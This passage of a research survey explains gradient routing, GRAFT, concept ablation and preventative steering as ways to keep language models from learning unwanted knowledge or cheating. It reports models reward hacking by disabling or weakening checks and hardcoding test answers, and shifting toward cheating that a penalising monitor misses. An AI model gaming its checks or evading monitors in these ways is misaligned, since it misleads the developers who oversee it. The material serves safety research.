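For example, a layer might have two hidden units, a retain unit with the value 2 and a forget unit with the value 3. Each unit has one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, and both outgoing weights lead to a single output, where the gradient is 0.5. An outgoing weight's gradient is the output gradient times the unit's value, which gives 1 for the retain unit and 1.5 for the forget unit. An activation mask on the retain unit stops the gradient from passing back through it, so its incoming weight doesn't change. But its outgoing weight still has a gradient of 1, because the mask changes neither the output gradient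 nor the unit's value. The unwanted text therefore updates a weight that stays in the finished model.

Selective gradient masking completes the backward pass and then sets the gradients of both of the retain unit's weights to zero. Another advantage of masking afterwards is that it leaves the gradients of forget parameters in earlier layers intact. Blocking the gradient at the retain unit during the backward pass changes those gradients, so the forget parameters learn from an incomplete signal.

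Shilov and colleagues tested this by leaving the outgoing weights unmasked in one variant of their method. The variant performed better on the content they wanted to keep, but at a given level of performance on that content, it removed less of the unwanted knowledge. The original method also masks only some layers, which could allow more leakage.

### Removing Spanish with some labels missing

In a controlled test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In each layer, the forget parameters were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units. To imitate a classifier that misses some texts, they moved a random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled class.

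When a filter missed even a few of the Spanish stories, the model became much better at Spanish. With masking, the loss on Spanish fell much more slowly as more Spanish went unlabelled, and it was higher than with filtering at every error rate above zero. When the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never seen any. Masking also did better than filtering for most combinations of missed texts and false alarms, though filtering matched it when the classifier found all the Spanish.

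To measure how much the retain parameters had learned, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. They then looked for the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as the masked model. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model had read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but was only as good as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. They call the ratio leakage:

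leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a model trained on filtered data learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With gradient routing, leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish data was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters.

These figures may be too favourable. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some tokens, which raises the loss by more than the lost knowledge alone would. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their other results by training a small adjustment to each token's score, but not in their leakage results. Spanish is also easy to target because it has its own vocabulary.

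### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the next test, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers added no errors to the labels this time, but articles on other subjects can contain biology that a label for the whole article doesn't show.

The experiment compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given loss on general subjects, masking gave a higher loss on biology than either filter. By the end of training, the masked model predicted biology about as well as an unfiltered model did after 1% of its training compute, compared with 4% to 5% for the filtered models. The masked model also retained more knowledge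 of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but less than the weakly filtered one.

The higher loss was spread over many biology tokens rather than concentrated in a few extreme ones. Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed military topics instead.

They then tried to restore each model's knowledge of biology by finetuning it on equal parts biology and other text. The table gives the number of biology tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology.

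| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| RMU | 13 million |

RMU, a conventional unlearning method, finetunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of unwanted text. Most of the knowledge apparently stays in the parameters, so a little training brings it back. Bringing it back in the masked model, by contrast, took about two thirds as many biology tokens as the whole dataset contains.

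The masked model was slightly worse at general text than the filtered ones, so it might have relearned biology more slowly simply because it was weaker. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their loss on general text matched the masked model's. Masking then did about as well as the weak filter. The masked model's loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only superficially removed. Masking therefore seems about as durable as filtering, but not more so.

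The token counts don't apply to other set-ups. Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter model, trained with document filtering, needed only 0.10 million tokens to catch up on medical papers. Shilov and colleagues also expect that users could supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, as they can with filtered models.

### Absorption

Masking works better than filtering when labels are missing, even though an unlabelled Spanish story updates the whole network, including the parameters the developer will keep. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. The labelled texts first train the forget parameters to predict the unwanted content. These parameters are also active when the model reads an unlabelled text of the same kind, and they help to predict it. The remaining error is small, so the rest of the network learns little from the text.

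Inoculation prompting is thought to weaken the gradient in a similar way, but it makes the text more probable by adding an instruction, whereas gradient routing uses a removable part of the network. When the developer deletes this part, the forget parameters, the text becomes less probable again.

A model trained on filtered data has to predict the Spanish stories that escaped the filter with its ordinary parameters, which therefore learn Spanish. Filtering throws away the labelled Spanish, whereas routing uses it to train the part of the network that absorbs the unlabelled Spanish.

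Some evidence for this comes from DEMix, an older method that Cloud and colleagues included in their comparison. DEMix sends forest stories through one block of neurons and all other stories through another. Only one block is active at a time, so the forest block can't contribute when a forest story is unlabelled, and DEMix failed whenever labels were incomplete. Absorption predicts this failure, although DEMix also differs from routing in other ways.

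Absorption may also extend to kinds of text that the developer didn't label. Cloud and colleagues trained a model while routing only the token "California" to one number in its internal state. Other tokens, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that number.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They took a bilingual model trained with perfect labels, gave it test stories without any masks, and measured

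relative gradient = length of the gradient / length of the parameters

separately for the forget and the retain parameters. Spanish stories mainly updated the forget parameters, and English stories mainly updated the retain parameters. This fits the theory. However, Spanish stories updated the retain parameters almost as strongly as English ones did, when complete absorption would have left them nearly unchanged.

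Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these updates matters as well as their length, since the retain parameters can receive a long gradient and still learn little Spanish. The test also used a model trained with perfect labels, so it shows only how an already specialised network would respond to a stray text, not how specialisation develops when labels are missing. The low leakage is better evidence because leakage measures what the retain parameters learned from unlabelled stories.

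Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, give a related explanation for a method without gradient masks. They trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and gave each article its own combination of removable neurons. The shared neurons receive conflicting updates from all the other articles, so an article's removable neurons are the first to learn facts found only in that article. Training then does little to store those facts in the shared neurons. The source of every article was known during training, though, so the experiment doesn't test missing labels.

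### One module per subject

Sometimes a developer wants to remove different subjects from a model for different users. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a model that keeps its knowledge of virology for a vetted biosecurity lab but lacks it everywhere else. Filtering requires a separate training run for each version of the model.

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, produces them all in one run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small block of neurons for each subject (a module) to every layer, beside the ordinary block (the core). On virology text, the model predicts with the core and the virology module. The module learns from every virology batch, while the core and the other shared parameters learn from only some, about half in the main experiment. On general text,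 the software occasionally switches on a random module as well, so that the core learns to work with or without one. Each module has its own optimiser, and a batch meant for one module leaves the others unchanged.

Roland and colleagues measure a model's performance by the fraction of training that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needed to reach the same loss. They call this fraction the compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means the tested model is as good as the ordinary model at the end of training, and 0.5 means it is as good as the ordinary model was halfway through.

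The first test of GRAM used a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. GRAM averaged a ratio of 0.95 on topics with the module on and 0.77 with it off, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for separately filtered models. The ratios for removed topics are high because a model can learn most of what it needs for a story on one topic from stories on the others.

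A more realistic test trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module made the model about as poor at the subject as filtering did, and it stayed that way after finetuning on about half a million tokens of the subject. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 combinations of subjects. The model worked well with all four modules on, although it had never been trained with all of them on at once.

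But developers may not need gradient routing when every text has a label. Roland and colleagues also trained a model on general text alone, froze it and finetuned a separate LoRA on each subject. This worked about as well as GRAM for keeping and removing single subjects, but performance fell when several LoRAs were active at once.

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering at every size, and the compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models still predicted these subjects better than the smaller ones did, so the falling ratio doesn't mean that the larger models knew less about them. The trend is less certain at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, because there was only one run at each size.

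GRAM clearly outperformed the alternatives when half the labels were missing. In this test of 400-million-parameter models, unlabelled texts activated and updated GRAM's core and all four modules, whereas filtering and the LoRA method had to treat these texts as general data. After the removal of all four subjects, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on those subjects, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. On general text, its ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the other two.

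Roland and colleagues think that absorption explains this result, but they did not test the explanation directly. They also had to shrink each module from 10% to 1.25% of the size of an ordinary block to make GRAM work well here. A developer who doesn't know how many labels are missing might find it hard to choose the right module size.

The labels in this test were missing at random, as in the experiments with Spanish and forest stories, so the remaining labels covered every kind of unwanted text. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds, such as dangerous virology described in everyday language, and the forget parameters might then never learn to predict that text. The result with "California" suggests that absorption can reach related content, but nobody knows how far. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as an open question.

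### What may not carry over to finetuning

These results all come from pretraining, starting with random parameters. A model about to be finetuned has already been trained on text about viruses, lies and cheating, and what it learned is spread throughout the network. Deleting the forget parameters after finetuning removes only what finetuning put there. Absorption may also be weaker, because a small change to the retain parameters might be enough to produce a behaviour the model already learned about in pretraining.

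Finetuning sets can also be much smaller than the data in these experiments, which gave the forget parameters millions of labelled tokens from which to specialise. For example, finetuning on 6,000 coding tasks caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Until the forget parameters have specialised, an unlabelled example trains the whole network.

Unwanted behaviour may also be harder to separate than an unwanted subject. Spanish and virology have distinctive vocabularies, but a program that cheats on a test can look much like one that solves the task. The forget parameters might encode useful programming skills along with the cheating, so removing them would remove both. The experiments measured how well models predict text, which doesn't directly show what they can do or how they will behave.

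When Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRAs in a 100-million-parameter model, the modules worked about as well as the usual blocks of neurons. So routing can work with the small additions common in finetuning, at least when the rest of the model trains at the same time. Their LoRA comparison also shows that finetuning can confine a new subject to a removable addition if the original model is frozen and the labels are complete.

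A developer could instead use routing in pretraining and finetune the model afterwards. But Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation between modules or gradually remove it. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies routing during finetuning by adding new retain and forget parameters to a pretrained model.

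## GRAFT: routing cheating into removable parameters during finetuning

Ward and colleagues use gradient routing to keep a pretrained model from learning to cheat during finetuning. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), needs only a monitor that catches some of the cheating. They tested it on models with up to 32 billion parameters, compared with up to 5 billion in earlier gradient routing experiments.

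### Two adapters and three kinds of update

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small blocks of new neurons to every layer, the retain adapter R and the forget adapter F. They work alongside the layer's existing feed-forward block, so for an input x the three together compute

output = feed-forward(x) + R(x) + F(x)

Both adapters start by adding zero, so finetuning begins from the original model, as it does with LoRA. In the largest experiment, the adapters together have about 126 million parameters, or 0.4% of the model's total.

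| Sample | Adapters on in the forward pass | Adapters the sample can update |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | Both | Forget adapter only, with its gradient doubled |
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| Anchor | Retain adapter only | Retain adapter only |

The three rows match the forget, unlabelled and retain classes that Shilov and colleagues used in pretraining. After training, the developer removes the forget adapter and deploys the model with only the retain adapter. Only the anchor updates train the model in that configuration.

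The doubling keeps the model as a whole learning from flagged samples at about the same rate. Suppose a flagged sample produces the gradient (3, 3), where the first parameter belongs to the retain adapter and the second to the forget adapter. A plain step of size 0.1 lowers the loss on this sample by about 1.8. Masking the first entry reduces this to 0.9, and doubling the second brings it back to 1.8. Without the doubling, the model as a whole would learn flagged behaviour more slowly than unflagged behaviour. In reinforcement learning, that would act like a mild penalty on whatever the monitor detects, which GRAFT is designed to avoid.

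Adam would undo this scaling, because it divides each parameter's gradient by its recent size. Suppose every batch has one flagged and one unflagged sample, and each gives a gradient of 1 for both a retain parameter and a forget parameter. Routing makes the total 1 + 0 = 1 for the retain parameter and 1 + 2 = 3 for the forget parameter. Adam then divides 1 by 1 and 3 by 3, so both parameters move equally far, though the flagged sample still doesn't affect which direction the retain parameter moves.

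Ward and colleagues therefore estimate the size from the gradient as it would have been without routing, which here is 2 for both parameters:

step = learning rate × routed gradient / size of unrouted gradient

The retain parameter now moves by 0.5 times the learning rate and the forget parameter by 1.5 times. The total is 2, the same as without routing. (Adam also averages the routed gradient over recent steps, which makes no difference when all batches are alike.)

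The researchers chose blocks of neurons because LoRA adapters separated the two kinds of behaviour less well. Two LoRAs on the same weight matrix W both add to it, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could be any matrices, the loss would have the same gradient with respect to both, and every unflagged sample would change them in the same way. The low rank of a real LoRA weakens this effect, but Ward and colleagues suspect that it still makes the two adapters similar. Blocks of neurons have their own hidden units, so they can respond differently to the same sample. Roland and colleagues had found that LoRA modules worked about as well as neurons, but in a small model trained from scratch.

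### Supervised finetuning with a fifth of the cheating labelled

The supervised experiment gives the most direct comparison with filtering and labelling. Its data come from Terminal Wrench, a collection of records of leading language models working through multi-turn coding tasks. In half of the training records, the model cheats to get a passing score. Ward and colleagues labelled a random fifth of these, so out of every 100 training records, 10 were labelled as cheating, 40 were unlabelled cheating records and 50 were unlabelled honest ones. A developer might have labels like these if reliable human review were too expensive to apply to every record.

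They then finetuned Qwen3-32B in several ways.

| Method | Use of labelled cheating | Use of unlabelled cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Ordinary training | Ordinary training |
| Perfect filtering | Removed | Removed |
| Filtering labelled records | Removed | Ordinary training |
| Inoculation prompting | Trained on with a request to cheat | Trained on with the same request |
| Gradient ascent | Gradient multiplied by a negative number | Ordinary training |
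| Inoculation adapter | Trains a first adapter, which is later removed | Trains a second adapter while the first is frozen |
| GRAFT without routing | Updates both adapters | Updates both adapters |
| GRAFT | Updates the forget adapter only | Updates both adapters |

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the gradient, as DETER does in pretraining. The researchers tried multipliers from −1 to −4 and reported the best result. For inoculation prompting, they tried two requests, one of which was a short paraphrase of the prompt that had produced the cheating records.

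They tested each model on 99 new tasks with exploitable grading, and a language model judged whether each solution was a cheat. With an ordinary prompt, only two of the finetuned models cheated on more than about 5% of the tasks: the one trained without intervention and the one trained after filtering out the labelled records. Filtering had little chance of working because it lowered the share of cheating in the data only from 50% to 44%. But GRAFT without routing also stayed below 5%, so this test gives little reason to think the masks help.

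The differences were much larger when the researchers prompted the models to get around the grading instead of solving the task. This test is useful because Dubiński and colleagues found, with inoculation prompting, that a behaviour can disappear under ordinary prompts and come back under others. The GRAFT model cheated on none of the 99 tasks. The original Qwen model and the perfectly filtered model each cheated on roughly 30%, and GRAFT without routing cheated on roughly 80%. The researchers read the GRAFT model's attempts and found that it always tried to solve the task honestly.

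Perfect filtering keeps finetuning from teaching the model to cheat, but it doesn't remove any tendency the model already had, which is probably why the filtered model cheated about as often as the original. The GRAFT model cheated much less often than either, although 44% of its unlabelled records contained cheating. Ward and colleagues show that routing caused this reduction, but not how. One possibility is that the forget adapter makes cheating too likely, and the honest records then train the retain adapter to correct for it. Removing the forget adapter would leave that correction in place, so GRAFT would push the model away from cheating as well as limit what it learns from the records.

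Such a push is not always desirable. The test prompt described an authorised exercise in a sandbox, so a model that solved the task honestly was not following its instructions. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can strongly reduce a tendency. A developer who wanted help finding flaws in grading software might have to leave the forget adapter on.

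The result also rests on a single training run for each method. With one attempt per task, zero cases of cheating out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. That uncertainty is small next to the gap of 30 percentage points, but results could vary by more than 3 points between training runs, and the experiment didn't measure that variation. The labels were also missing at random, as in the pretraining experiments, so the labelled records were a representative sample of all the cheating.

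Clean anchor data were not necessary here. The anchor updates used a random 1% of the unlabelled records, so nearly half of them trained the retain adapter directly on cheating. Ward and colleagues think a little of this training is tolerable in supervised finetuning, where the data are fixed. It could be riskier in reinforcement learning, because a model that starts to cheat produces more examples of cheating to learn from.

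### Adapters that are frozen in advance

The inoculation adapter in this comparison is closely related to GRAFT. *Inoculation Adapters* proposes it as a replacement for inoculation prompting. The developer first trains a LoRA on examples that show only the unwanted trait, then freezes it and leaves it attached while training a second LoRA on data that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Since the frozen LoRA already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second one to learn it. The developer deploys the model with only the second LoRA.

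The method can work where no prompt elicits the trait. In one experiment, the training answers were in French but encoded with a cipher that shifts each letter. The goal was for the model to learn French but not the cipher. The original model couldn't write in the cipher when asked, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French and did not reliably learn the cipher, even though it never saw an unencoded French word during this training. In another experiment, the adapters suppressed hate speech. Inoculation prompting failed there because the safety-trained model refused to write hate speech when prompted.

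On average over nine experiments, the inoculation adapters balanced keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one better than inoculation prompting and three other methods did, but the margins of error are too wide to show how much better. The basic version of the adapters also left fewer and weaker hidden triggers (prompts that revive the unwanted trait) than inoculation prompting.

A more elaborate version adds trainable gates that turn down the frozen LoRA for some tokens and the trainable LoRA for others. It kept more of the wanted trait than the basic version, but it suppressed the unwanted trait less and left more hidden triggers. This is close to gradient routing, because turning down a LoRA for a token also shrinks the gradient it receives from that token. However, the gates are learned during training, whereas in GRAFT the monitor controls the routing.

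GRAFT also trains its forget adapter alongside the retain adapter, instead of training it first and then freezing it. GRAFT did better than the frozen adapter in Ward and colleagues' experiment, but they trained the frozen adapter only on the labelled cheating records, while *Inoculation Adapters* uses a separate set of examples made for the purpose. A larger or more varied set might have narrowed the gap.

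### Reinforcement learning and the monitor's blind spots

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. It makes several attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A monitor's mistakes can do more harm here than in supervised finetuning, because the model can move toward the kinds of cheating the monitor misses.

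Ward and colleagues illustrate this with SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, and simple questions about objects. For questions about colour, a flawed reward function adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor detects all of them except "indeed". The last column below shows the results when the developer subtracts 2 from the reward of every flagged answer.

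| Answer | Reward | Flagged? | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −0.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |

With the penalty, the answer with "indeed" scores best, and the model trained this way used the word consistently. Leaving flagged answers out of training has much the same effect, because the best-scoring answers that remain contain "indeed". GRAFT leaves the rewards unchanged, so "actually" still scores as well as "indeed" and switching words brings no extra reward. The monitor affects only which adapter learns from the answer.

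GRAFT changes how the training algorithm, GRPO, turns rewards into updates. GRPO rates each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for attempts at the same task, then divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose two flagged attempts earn 1 each and two unflagged attempts earn 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so before the division the unflagged attempts are rated +0.25 and −0.75. The retain adapter learns only from these two, and on balance they would push it away from whatever the model had written. GRAFT averages only the unflagged rewards, which gives an average of 0.5 and ratings of +0.5 and −0.5.

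The main reinforcement-learning experiment used Qwen3-8B and an environment called Countdown-Code. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns its solution and the code that checks it. It can therefore cheat by disabling the check, weakening it or substituting an easier problem. The monitor catches every disabled check and nothing else. The researchers first finetuned the model on examples that gave it a small tendency to cheat in all of these ways, so that reinforcement learning could amplify it.

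| Model | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| No intervention | Most, by disabling the check |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | About 26%, by weakening the check |
| GRAFT without routing | About 22% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter still on | Up to 38%, by disabling the check |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the one kind of cheating that the monitor could detect, so a developer relying on the monitor might conclude that the model was honest. Ward and colleagues found that a developer who saw only the flawed reward and the rate of flagged cheating would choose, from the baseline models, one trained with the penalty. That model cheated on 28% of its attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made no real difference.

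With GRAFT, the unflagged kinds of cheating never spread, and removing the forget adapter took away the flagged kind. The 1.6% result is an average over eight training runs, so it is more reliable than the supervised result. GRAFT achieved this even though every attempt, including those that cheated, still earned its full reward.

Inoculation prompting reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Preventative steering, which adds a direction associated with cheating to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards, did not eliminate cheating either. The comparison may be a little unfair to inoculation prompting, because the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for the other main methods but not for this one. In a variant where only half of the tasks allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

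SmolLM2 trained on six toy tasks, including the questions about objects. On average, GRAFT left less cheating than any other method compared. Before removal, the model used flagged and unflagged kinds of cheating alike, which suggests that it had not learned which kinds the monitor missed. These results are less clean than those for Qwen3-8B because the retain adapter did train against the monitor to some extent. The anchor updates, a fifth of each batch, used the same tasks with a penalty on flagged attempts. When the researchers replaced these anchors with prompts that offered no chance to cheat, the cheating rate after removal was still zero.

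The researchers also made the monitor flag only half, a quarter or a tenth of the cheating it could detect. GRAFT left less cheating than the penalty did at each level, and often reduced cheating considerably even at a tenth.

These experiments test how routing copes with errors that aren't random, a question Roland and colleagues had left open. However, the monitors' blind spots were simple and stayed the same throughout. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary of the work, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors. A developer would more likely use a language model as the monitor, and its mistakes would be harder to characterise. It would also sometimes flag honest work, which the monitors in these experiments were not set up to do. Each false alarm would train useful behaviour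 into the forget adapter, which the developer later removes.

Ward and colleagues also chose tasks on which a penalty was known to fail, and did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. A penalty from a very accurate monitor may work better than routing. A developer with several monitors could use the reliable ones for penalties and the others for routing.

### Why the retain adapter does not learn to cheat

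An unflagged cheating attempt updates both adapters, so it isn't obvious why the retain adapter learns so little from it. The amount depends roughly on three factors:

learning = number of unflagged cheats × size of each update × share that goes to the retain adapter

Ward and colleagues propose a mechanism that would reduce each of them.

A lack of exploration would reduce the number. Once the model earns high rewards from flagged cheating, it has little to gain from discovering another kind. This explanation fits the results for Qwen3-8B, where the unflagged kinds did not spread. It can't explain the supervised results, because the records in supervised training are fixed in advance. It also doesn't explain the toy tasks where the model kept cheating in unflagged ways throughout training.

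Inoculation would make each update smaller. If what the forget adapter learns from labelled cheating also makes unlabelled cheating more probable, the gradient from an unlabelled case shrinks, much as it does under an inoculation prompt. Since GRAFT did better than a frozen inoculation adapter, Ward and colleagues infer that inoculation by a fixed adapter is not the whole explanation. But GRAFT's forget adapter also trained on the unlabelled cheating, which was about four times as common as labelled cheating. This may simply have made it better at inoculating, so the comparison is weak evidence for another mechanism.

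Absorption would reduce the retain adapter's share. If the forget adapter already contains features that are useful for cheating, an update may strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter. (Cloud and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include the smaller updates as well.) The evidence for absorption here is weak. In exploratory tests on toy tasks, gradient lengths did not clearly separate the two adapters, unlike in Shilov and colleagues' experiments.

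Both inoculation and absorption require the forget adapter to learn something more general than the flagged cheats. To see whether it did, the researchers tested the Qwen3-8B model on programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site. With both adapters on, the model cheated on 39.6% of its attempts, compared with 11.5% before reinforcement learning and 9.9% after the forget adapter was removed. It mostly cheated by writing the expected answers of the visible tests into its code, a trick that Countdown-Code doesn't allow. Models trained with the penalty used the same trick on 29% of LeetCode problems, so the harm from a blind spot can also spread to new tasks.

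The forget adapter's learning was still fairly narrow. Ward and colleagues changed the prompts in five ways to make them less like those in training. The forget adapter continued to produce much more cheating in only one of these variants. In the others, the cheating rate was within about two percentage points of the rate before reinforcement learning.

GRAFT fails to remove unflagged kinds of cheating when what the forget adapter learns does not extend to them. In one toy task, the model adds numbers and earns extra reward for the same four words as in the banana example. When the researchers swapped the flagged and unflagged forms of cheating, the GRAFT model still cheated about 60% of the time after the forget adapter was removed. The same swap did little harm in two other tasks, where the monitor still caught a substantial share of the cheating. GRAFT's success may therefore depend heavily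 on which kinds of cheating the monitor catches, and a developer cannot directly check this for kinds that nobody has noticed.

A different problem arises when the model cheats on every attempt. This happened in a variant of a sorting task, where the model cheated even on attempts that earned no reward, so it produced no honest solutions for training to reinforce. Routing can't help because it doesn't change the rewards. The penalty did slightly better because it made honest attempts worthwhile in more cases.

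### Routing without labels

GRAFT needs some labels, though it can work with few. Ward and colleagues mention a concurrent 2026 blog post that tries to avoid labels by using steering vectors. A steering vector is the average difference between a model's internal activations on two sets of texts, in this case pairs of cheating and honest solutions written for the purpose. The experiments used Qwen3-4B and programming problems with a loophole in the grading.

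One approach used the steering vector as the monitor. This seemed to work, but a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves worked just as well. The early cheating examples came from another source, while the model wrote the honest attempts itself, so almost any meaningful vector could distinguish them. Once the model wrote all the attempts itself, none of the vectors was accurate enough.

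The other approach used the vector to set the starting values of two LoRAs, with no monitor or masks. One LoRA started out tilted toward cheating and the other away from it, in the hope that each would attract the matching updates. After training, the model cheated on 52.9% of the test problems with both LoRAs on and 19.5% with the cheating LoRA removed, a relative reduction of about 63%.

This looks like absorption without any labels, but the vector may have contributed little to the drop in cheating. In a control run with the direction reversed, the final model cheated on about 22% of the problems, only slightly more than the 19.5% with the original direction. Much of the reduction could therefore come from deleting half of what the model had learned, regardless of which half. The experiments were also small, with as few as 32 test problems in an evaluation and 30 training steps in these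 runs.

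## Removing or protecting chosen directions in the update

The steering vectors in those experiments were a poor substitute for GRAFT's monitor. But a developer can also use a direction without sorting training samples, by controlling how finetuning changes the model along that direction. Some methods act on a direction that represents something unwanted, and others protect directions that the model's good behaviour depends on.

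### Removing a concept during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in July 2025. Models often represent a concept, such as violence, as a direction in their activations. CAFT removes the directions of unwanted concepts during finetuning and restores them when the model is used.

If h is a layer's activation and v is a direction of length 1, the next layer receives

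h′ = h − (h·v)v

For example, if h is (3, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the component along v is 2.6 and h′ is (1.44, −1.08). The same thing happens to the gradient in the backward pass. If g is the gradient with respect to h′, the gradient that reaches h is

g − (g·v)v

because moving h along v no longer changes anything the later layers receive. A gradient of (4, 2) becomes (1.6, −1.2), as in the earlier example of projection, although there the numbers were parameters and here they are activations.

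The weights before the layer get no signal through it to produce more of the concept. The weights after it can't learn to respond to the concept, because their input always has a zero component along the concept's direction. Training therefore has to lower the loss in some other way.

Casademunt and colleagues used principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders to look for directions. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations differ most between the original model and an ordinarily finetuned copy. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept. The researchers then examined the text that activated each direction and chose the directions that looked unwanted. They used only the training data and the finetuned model's answers to generic prompts, so the method could in principle work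 when a developer can't produce the bad behaviour in a test.

In the main experiment, the researchers finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct on insecure code. Some of the directions they removed responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. With directions from principal component analysis, CAFT reduced emergent misalignment by a factor of 18 in Qwen and 6 in Mistral, and the models could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples was a much worse way to get the same reduction. Directions the researchers chose by interpretation also worked better than random directions or the largest ones, which suggests that the interpretations were at least partly right.

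The other experiments used training data in which a misleading cue always pointed to the correct answer. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but the correct pronoun also always matched gender stereotypes about professions. In another, each prompt contained two questions, and the model had to learn which one to ignore. When the researchers reversed the cue at test time, models trained with ordinary finetuning usually answered wrongly. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Filtering couldn't have helped, because every training example contained the cue.

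Sparse autoencoders worked better than principal component analysis on these tasks, but worse for insecure code. CAFT failed when the two questions were about subject–verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate directions for such similar concepts.

### When other directions take over

CAFT prevents the model from using certain directions, but it doesn't determine what the model learns instead. The developer may also have missed a representation of the unwanted concept.

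Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a related method on this problem in *BLOCK-EM*. They chose 20 features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned copy. During finetuning, they penalized changes in these features only when a feature moved beyond its value in the original model in the harmful direction.

Finetuning on bad financial advice normally made 40% of the model's answers to general questions misaligned. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad training data. Averaged over six domains, a strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, but reduced the model's tendency to give the bad advice it was trained on by only about 4%.

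But when training continued for more epochs, the misalignment gradually returned. This happened even when the researchers froze all the layers after the penalised one, so it did not depend on changes to those layers. A new search in the same layer found more features that could control misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower. This suggests that the model was using other directions in the same layer. CAFT might have the same weakness in long runs, though it removes a direction completely instead of penalising changes along it.

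### Adding the unwanted direction

Preventative steering does what seems to be the opposite of CAFT. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed it in July 2025 in *Persona Vectors*, and it was one of the baselines for GRAFT. The persona vector v is a steering vector that the developer computes from the model's answers with and without a trait, such as being evil. During finetuning, the layer passes on

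h + εv

where ε sets the strength, and the developer stops adding the vector after training.

Suppose an activation of 3 along v fits the training data best, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary finetuning pushes the model's own activation up towards 3. If the developer adds 2, the total is 3, so the model has nothing left to learn along v. If the developer adds 5, the total is 6, so training pushes the model's own activation down towards −2. When the developer then removes the added vector, the model may show less of the trait than it did before finetuning.

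In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They finetuned it on openly malicious answers and had a judge score how evil the model was afterwards, from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary finetuning. With preventative steering, it was 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. At strength 2, the gradient along the persona vector had reversed, so training pushed the model away from the trait.

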